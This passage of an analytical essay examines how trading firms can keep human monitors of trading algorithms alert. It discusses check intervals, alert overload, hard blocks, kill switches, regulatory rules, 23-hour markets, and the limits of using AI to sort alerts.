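Researchers would therefore need a standard for how often a trader should check. A simple approach is to balance the cost of checking against the cost of finding a fault late. Suppose faults that set off no alert occur r times an hour, each costs L dollars an hour until someone notices, and one check costs c dollars of the trader's time. If the trader checks every T hours, a fault will run for T ÷ 2 hours on average, so:

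cost per hour = c ÷ T + r × L × T ÷ 2

This cost is lowest when T = √(2c ÷ rL). If a check costs $1, a silent fault occurs once in 1,000 hours, and the fault loses $10,000 a minute, the trader should check about every three and a half minutes. If the fault is a hundred times rarer, the best interval is about 35 minutes. A trader who checks every 30 minutes is complacent in the first case but not in the second.

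A firm could then record where its traders look over several weeks, and occasionally freeze a price on a test feed without warning them. If automation binds traders as closely as Seyfert believes, they should keep up their checks through long periods without faults and quickly notice a frozen price without an audible alert. If they are complacent, their checks should become less frequent as weeks pass without a fault, fall below the standard, and increase for a while after a fault.

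The recordings would have to include quiet mornings, since traders can be expected to be alert when the jobs data come out. Researchers would also have to separate complacency from the vigilance decrement, which should develop within a shift and ease after a break. Eye-tracking may help with the related problem of distinguishing reduced vigilance from disengagement. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) reports that people's eye movements when they have disengaged from a supervisory task differ from those when they are less vigilant.

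### Experiments with trading robots

A few experiments have put people in charge of trading robots, but they measured prices and profits instead of attention. In *Humans in charge of trading robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2024), 137 participants at two Australian universities traded an asset whose true value they could calculate. In 13 of the 17 sessions, participants could trade by hand and also launch simple robots to buy or sell at a price they chose. Some participants could halt their robots at will, while others had to leave them running. A third group also paid a penalty if they didn't launch a robot in time.

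Mispricing was as large with robots as with manual trading alone, although the researchers had expected people to plan more carefully when they used robots and so bring prices closer to the asset's true value. The gap between buying and selling prices was wider in the early periods, and sudden price jumps and crashes were significantly more common when robots were compulsory.

Being able to halt a robot made no clear difference to mispricing. But the researchers didn't plant any faults, so the experiment can't show whether people would have stopped a faulty robot in time.

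People who could halt their robots did so often. In a typical period of a few minutes, the participants in a session together launched robots 11.2 times and halted them 9.4 times. The paper's text says that they halted about a third of the robots, but this figure is the number of halts divided by the number of orders the robots sent.

Participants often had a good reason to halt their robots, so the many halts may not reflect an urge to interfere. The asset's true value fell by 50 cents every period, so a robot with a fixed price soon went out of date. Participants also had little chance to get bored, because they had so much to do and only a few minutes per period.

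In *For Better or For Worse* (Asparouhova, Cai and colleagues, 2022), participants had even less to supervise, because they couldn't stop a robot after launching it and the robots couldn't make trades that left their owners worse off. With robots available, participants achieved 84% of the possible gains from trade, compared with 55% when they traded by hand, and the weakest manual traders improved the most. The researchers attribute this partly to the robots relieving people of the burden of monitoring the market. This is a good argument for delegating to robots that can't make bad trades, but real trading algorithms can make them.

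The closest thing to a test of fault detection was an accident. In an experiment by Cartlidge and Dave Cliff, people traded in a simple market alongside robots, and a bug made the robots trade at prices far from where supply and demand balanced. Baxter and Cartlidge report that nobody spotted the bug during the session and that only extensive analysis afterwards revealed it. This is an anecdote, and nobody was looking for faults, since the participants were there to trade and the researchers thought the robots worked.

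Researchers could recreate the accident by giving participants a trading algorithm that occasionally ignores its price limit and timing how long they take to halt it. To resemble a trader's shift, the sessions would have to last hours, with almost nothing going wrong.

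## What can a trading firm do about inattention and excess alerts?

A trading firm's best protection against inattention is to rely more on controls that work even when nobody is watching, such as hard blocks and automatic shutdowns. Fixing the causes of needless alerts also gives traders more reason to read the rest. Shorter monitoring shifts, a second person watching and simulated faults for practice may improve the monitoring that remains, but they take up staff time, and the evidence for them comes mostly from other fields.

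The main EU, UK and US rules require firms to monitor their trading, but don't limit how long one person may watch or how many alerts that person may receive.

### Shorter watches and second watchers

Mackworth's participants did best in their first half-hour, and a half-hour break could reduce or even eliminate the later decline. A desk that runs from 7am to 8pm could copy this by having two people alternate every half-hour. The person off watch could write code, so the firm would still get some work for the second salary. But there would be 25 handovers a day, which would take 50 minutes if each lasted two minutes. Handovers are also risky because the new person may not know the algorithm or what happened that morning. Citigroup's monitoring passed to an unfamiliar desk eight minutes before the mistaken basket of May 2022 went out.

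A cheaper option is to interrupt the watch briefly. In the laboratory, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also greatly reduced the decline in vigilance. They may add little for traders who already take calls and write code, but they suit a dedicated operator, who has few other interruptions.

RTS 6 already requires a second watcher, in the risk function. This helps most when the two people are unlikely to miss the same thing. If both rely on the firm's own position screen and it is wrong, both will be misled. The second person could instead watch a "drop copy", which FIA describes as a near-real-time report of a firm's activity on a trading venue. RTS 6 requires firms to reconcile their own logs with outside records, and to do so in real time if the outside data is supplied in real time. A similar comparison revealed the £93,000 error at the commodity firm.

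Covering one extra seat for 13 hours a day, five days a week, takes 65 hours a week, or more than one and a half full-time jobs. Two watchers may each assume the other is dealing with an alert, so the firm should name one person to deal with it. The second watcher also needs a definite task, such as reconciling positions every 15 minutes. Airline pilots' minds wandered about twice as often when they were monitoring a colleague's highly automated flight as when they were responsible for the flight themselves.

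### Work and practice for quiet hours

Many traders write code while their algorithms run, and the evidence is mixed on whether this helps them monitor. The distracted drone operators who did well in an MIT study kept returning to the screen, so a firm should probably choose side work that traders can easily put down, such as reviewing a colleague's code. A trader should hand monitoring over to someone else before a long client call.

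A timer could remind traders to check feeds, positions and rejections. A 20-second check every ten minutes would take two minutes an hour, plus the time a programmer needs to get back into a problem after each interruption. Traders may also learn to dismiss the timer, since it is one more alert that usually requires no action. Making them type in a number from the screen would show that they had looked, although Bainbridge warned that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

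A firm could also make faults less rare by inserting fake ones. Airport security software does this by adding pictures of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags. On a trading desk, software could freeze one price on the trader's screen, without changing the data the algorithm uses, and time how long the trader takes to report it. Laboratory results suggest this would help, since people detect a larger share of signals when signals are more common, and feedback reduced the decline in detection in Mackworth's test.

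Inserted faults would also let the firm measure a trader's miss rate, which it can't get from incident reports. If a trader misses 10 of 50 inserted faults over a year, the miss rate is 20%. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%, but most firms probably know far less than that now.

A trader might halt a real strategy because of a fake fault, or ignore a real fault because it looks like another drill. A "suspected fault" button would reduce both risks. The trader would press it whenever something looked wrong, and the software would immediately show whether it was a drill. The inserted faults should also trigger no alerts, because fake alerts would add to the number that need no action.

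### Fewer and clearer alerts

The best way to get rid of an alert is to fix its cause. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, Citigroup's staff saw a rejected order too late in a 2018 incident, and the firm then changed its software to check orders against each exchange's limit and prevent rejections for breaching it.

If a firm can't fix the cause of an alert, it has to decide whether anyone needs to receive it. In its supervisory statement *Algorithmic trading* (SS5/18, 2018), the PRA expects firms to keep an inventory of their risk controls. The inventory should record whether each control changes the trading or only notifies someone, and who receives its alerts and when. A firm could use it to find alerts that go to people who can't act on them.

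ESMA also expects firms to count how often their pre-trade controls are triggered. The count alone doesn't show which controls are useful, since a control that stopped 400 orders may have stopped 400 mistakes or none. The firm needs to record what the trader did each time and whether that was the right response.

Firms can remove too many alerts. A filter at Citigroup hid all but eight of 234 suspension alerts from the risk-control team, and Linklaters advises firms not to over-filter what their monitoring teams receive. It is safer to send minor alerts to a log and use software to detect a sudden increase. Forty stale-price messages in a morning may be normal for a desk, but 400 in ten minutes would deserve attention. Firms should also set an end date for any loosened threshold. Citigroup's pandemic setting lasted two years partly because nobody had to renew it.

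Ranking alerts helps people who can't deal with them all at once. After the 2018 incident, Citigroup's internal review called for ranking alerts by order value and by whether they needed attention before the closing auction. This costs little once the software exists, but ranking by value could put alerts without an order value at the bottom, where Knight's emails about Power Peg would have been. FIA recommends that exchanges make emergency messages look different from normal business communications, which would be sensible inside a firm too.

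Grouping could have reduced the 284 large-order alerts at Citigroup to a single message: "One trader has sent 284 orders above $25m, worth $189bn in total." A person covering an unfamiliar screen could understand that in a few seconds. Grouping needn't delay the warning, because the software could send the first alert immediately and update the total as more orders arrived. The main risk is that grouping hides an unrelated problem, such as a failed price feed, which should have its own alert.

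The grouped message also shows what is happening in the market, unlike Knight's "Power Peg disabled". A warning that includes the order's figures looks slightly different each time, which may slow habituation, as changing warnings did in the brain-scan study. But clear wording makes a wrong number more persuasive, so a firm that adds totals to its warnings has to make sure the totals are right.

### Controls that don't need attention

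A hard block works even if nobody reads it, but someone has to set it at the right level. Citigroup's hard blocks stopped $248bn of orders while the trader was overriding soft blocks. The firm later cut its limit on the value of an order in a single share from $2bn to $250m. Under the lower limit, the 291 orders that passed the blocks could have totalled at most about $73bn, instead of $196bn. That is still more than 1,000 times what the trader meant to sell, so the firm also needed a limit on the whole basket.

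Linklaters concludes from the Citigroup notices that regulators expect four kinds of hard block. These limit the value of a basket, the value of an order in one share, the order's size relative to normal trading volume, and its price.

Hard blocks also stop orders that people want to send. In *Keeping Risk at Bay*, a Global Trading interview about risk controls, Neal Goldstein expected brokers to pause questionable algorithmic orders a couple of times a day, particularly large orders in thinly traded shares. He said orders above volume thresholds were far more common than orders with an accidental extra zero. Goldstein was giving a forecast rather than a count, but his comments suggest that a strict volume block would mostly stop deliberate orders.

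A firm can use the override procedure in RTS 6 to release a good order that was blocked, but the price may move while the trader waits for approval. If two good orders a day need an override, the approver will see about 500 a year and may start to approve them without looking. The firm would then have the same problem as with soft blocks, but with a more senior person. Traders might also be tempted to split a blocked order into smaller ones, which ESMA expects firms to prevent.

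An automatic shutdown stops a running algorithm, much as a hard block stops an order. SS5/18 expects firms to have both manual and automated kill switches and to test how quickly they work. FIA's 2010 recommendations for trading firms let a system respond to an unusual price move with an alert, a pause or an automatic shutdown.

The right choice depends on how often the trigger is correct. Suppose q is the share of triggers that come from a real fault, S is the extra loss the firm avoids by stopping at once instead of waiting for a person, and C is the cost of a needless stop. Automatic shutdown is worthwhile if:

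q × S > (1 − q) × C

The price-feed alert was real 1 time in 21, so automatic shutdown is worthwhile only if the saving per real fault (S) is more than 20 times the cost of a needless stop (C). If a needless stop costs $5,000, shutdown must save more than $100,000 per real fault. Knight lost more than that per second on average. If a strategy loses only a few hundred dollars an hour when its feed freezes, it is better to let the trader decide whether to stop it.

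A firm can lessen the harm from needless stops by letting traders reduce their positions after a shutdown. FIA advises allowing trades that close positions even if those trades may breach a limit, and suggests that a faulty system could switch to a parallel one instead of stopping. SS5/18 allows only a person to restart trading after a kill switch has stopped it, and calls for a written procedure that identifies who can do so and what they should consider. The procedure matters because someone who has restarted the same algorithm ten times after false alarms may not investigate the eleventh stop.

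### Redesigning a 711-line warning

A single warning that gave the basket's total value might have worked no better than Citigroup's 711-line pop-up, because the trader saw a total of about $196bn in the second pop-up and still clicked "OK". Requiring the trader to type something is more promising, but what they have to type matters.

If the box displays $444,000,000,000 and asks the trader to copy it, someone in a hurry can copy the digits without thinking about them. A better box would hide the total and ask, "How many dollars' worth of shares do you intend to sell?" The trader would presumably have typed 58,000,000. The software could then compare the basket's real value with the intended value:

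$444bn ÷ $58m ≈ 7,655

It would refuse to send the order if the two differed by more than, say, 10%, so the trader wouldn't have to notice anything. Even the faulty field that showed −58,000,000 would have done no harm, because it matched what the trader was about to type.

The table is based on the assumption that the box appears for baskets above $100m, where the desk already had a soft block, and that the firm adds a $4bn hard block like the one in New York.

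| Mistake | Total with an "OK" button | Typing the intended total | $4bn hard block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $58m typed as units, creating a $444bn basket | Trader may click through | Stops it | Stops it |
| Extra zero turns $58m into $580m | Trader may click through | Stops it | Doesn't stop it |
| Extra zero turns $5.8m into $58m | Doesn't appear | Doesn't appear | Doesn't stop it |
| Trader misreads a $58m request as $580m | Trader may click through | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
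| Trader sells $200m of shares instead of buying them | Trader may click through | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |

The hard block would have been enough on 2 May 2022. The typed total is most useful for the $580m mistake, which is too small to trigger the hard block but ten times what the trader intended. Neither control helps if the trader has misunderstood the client, because the trader will type the same wrong number twice. In that case, someone else would have to check the order against the client's original request.

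A basket with the right total can still contain one order that is far too large for its market, so the new box should keep a few of the 711 lines, perhaps those for the three orders largest relative to normal trading volume. It also needs a rule for missing prices, which disabled Citigroup's soft block on the total. If the software can't calculate a total from live prices, it could use the previous day's closing prices or stop the order.

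Typing a number takes about ten seconds. This hardly matters for four baskets a day, but for 200 it would take more than half an hour, and traders would look for shortcuts. If they pasted the total from the order, the pasted number would contain the same mistake as the order, and the software would not catch it. A firm can discourage this by disabling pasting and setting the threshold high enough that the box rarely appears.

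### What the rules require

RTS 6 and SS5/18 deal directly with algorithmic trading, while the US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, covers brokers and dealers that can trade directly on an exchange, whether or not they use algorithms. The SEC introduced the rule in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) to make these firms limit the financial and other risks of that access.

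| | RTS 6 (EU and UK) | SS5/18 (UK) | US market access rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human monitoring | The trader and an independent risk function must monitor in real time whenever the firm sends orders | The firm's policy must set minimum requirements for monitoring and for escalating breaches of limits | Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades |
| Alerts | They must appear within five seconds, and staff must respond in a timely manner | The firm must record who receives each control's alerts and when | No specific standard for real-time alerts |
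| Workload and fatigue | A "sufficient number of staff", but no limit on hours or alerts | No specific requirement | No specific requirement |

RTS 6 comes closest to addressing workload, but a firm could employ enough people and still give one of them more on screen than a person can monitor. RTS 6 requires firms to review their market-manipulation surveillance every year, including how well it minimises false alerts, but has no matching requirement for the real-time alerts that traders receive.

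The annual stress test could fill part of this gap. RTS 6 requires firms to test their systems and monitoring procedures with twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. A firm could count the alerts the test produces and ask whether the people on duty could handle them. If the busiest hour produced 90 alerts per person, doubling the volume might produce 180 an hour, or one every 20 seconds. The professional operators in the Louisiana experiment began to fall behind at that rate.

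Recent guidance has tightened expectations about controls more than about people. ESMA's non-binding 2026 briefing followed a review that regulators carried out because of the 2022 Nordic flash crash. ESMA found that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but that practices often differed and weren't always robust. It wants repeated soft blocks to trigger an alert for real-time monitoring staff. This could reveal a trader clicking through warnings, but on a desk where soft blocks are routine, it would give the monitoring staff a new set of routine alerts.

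The FCA's 2025 review found that all ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, although some hadn't clearly defined who was responsible for them. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) adds that the regulator used attestations with two firms. In an attestation, a firm formally confirms that it has met a requirement. The review's published findings cover governance, testing, risk controls and market-abuse surveillance, but not how well traders watch their algorithms in real time. A firm could therefore do well in the review without knowing how long its traders take to notice a frozen price.

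### Watching for 23 hours a day

US share trading is moving towards 23 hours a day, five days a week. According to Free Writings' *FINRA Forward A Year of Progress Report Highlights Achievements* (2026), FINRA, which oversees US brokers, has changed its trade-reporting rules to make extended hours easier. FINRA's *Rule Filings* show that it is also adapting its rules to SEC-approved overnight price bands, which limit the prices at which shares can trade.

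A 23-hour market is open for 115 hours a week, about three and a half times as long as the regular US session. Staffing one seat for those hours would take almost three full-time people, or almost six if two people watch at once, before allowing for holidays and illness. A firm that trades all night with its daytime staff would have to lengthen their shifts or give each person more to watch.

Borch and colleagues reported that night traders in the 23-hour futures market sometimes fell asleep. A firm with offices in several time zones could have each office supervise the algorithms during its own daytime. This avoids the body-clock problem, but it adds handovers, and the people supervising an algorithm may not have built it.

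Smaller firms can run fewer strategies at night, with tighter limits and automatic shutdowns. A needless shutdown should also cost less when there is less trading to miss, although closing a position may be harder when few people are trading. The overnight price bands will help with extreme prices, but not with an algorithm that keeps buying at ordinary ones. A firm can also choose not to trade at night, but its existing positions may still gain or lose value overnight.

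### Does AI sorting remove the problem or move it?

AI software can look up the order behind an alert, compare the order's price with other feeds and check the news. It can then close the alert or pass it to a person with an explanation. It doesn't get bored, and a burst of several hundred alerts needn't overwhelm it. But somebody still has to check whether it has closed any alerts that mattered.

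The earlier price-feed example produced 2,097 alerts, of which 99 were real. Suppose an AI sorter passes on 97% of the real alerts and closes 95% of the false ones:

| | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before sorting | 99 | 1,998 | 1 in 21 |
| Passed to the trader | 96 | 100 | About 1 in 2 |
| Closed by the AI | 3 | 1,898 | About 1 in 634 |

This is a large improvement for a trader who used to dismiss half the alerts without looking. If they now take every alert seriously, they will act on 96 real ones instead of about 50.

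The person who checks the closed alerts has a much worse job. Only 1 in 634 is a mistake, whereas about 1 movement in 150 was a signal in Mackworth's clock test. Reading all 1,901 would also use up most of the time the AI saved. In this example, sorting reduces the monitoring problem, but people are especially likely to miss the mistakes that remain among the closed alerts.

Some of the firms in the FCA's review already check random samples of closed market-abuse alerts, and a firm could do the same with alerts that an AI has closed. A random sample of 50 of the 1,901 would have only about an 8% chance of including any of the three mistakes. Sampling works much better when the AI keeps making the same mistake. If it also wrongly closed 226 alerts about one fault, as many as Citigroup's filter hid, a sample of 50 would almost certainly include one of them.

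Repeated mistakes are a particular risk with AI sorting. A tired person may dismiss one alert but read the next, whereas a sorter that misclassifies a new kind of fault may close every alert about it. Retraining can introduce such an error. ESMA says trading firms should consider new tests after changing alert triggers or retraining machine-learning components. A firm could test its sorter by inserting faults, including kinds absent from its training data.

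The sorter's explanations may also encourage automation bias. A trader who reads "Price confirmed by second feed; no action needed" has little reason to open the second feed, even if the AI has misread it. Showing both prices beside the explanation would let the trader check the claim at a glance. The firm could also hide the AI's recommendation on a small share of alerts and compare the trader's decisions with and without it.

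Sampling is good enough for market-abuse alerts, which staff often investigate the next day, but a live algorithm can lose a lot of money before anyone reviews the sample. For live trading, the firm could let the AI rank and explain every alert but close only those below a fixed value. Ordinary software could count the closed alerts and call a person if the number suddenly rose, even if the AI had classified each one as harmless.
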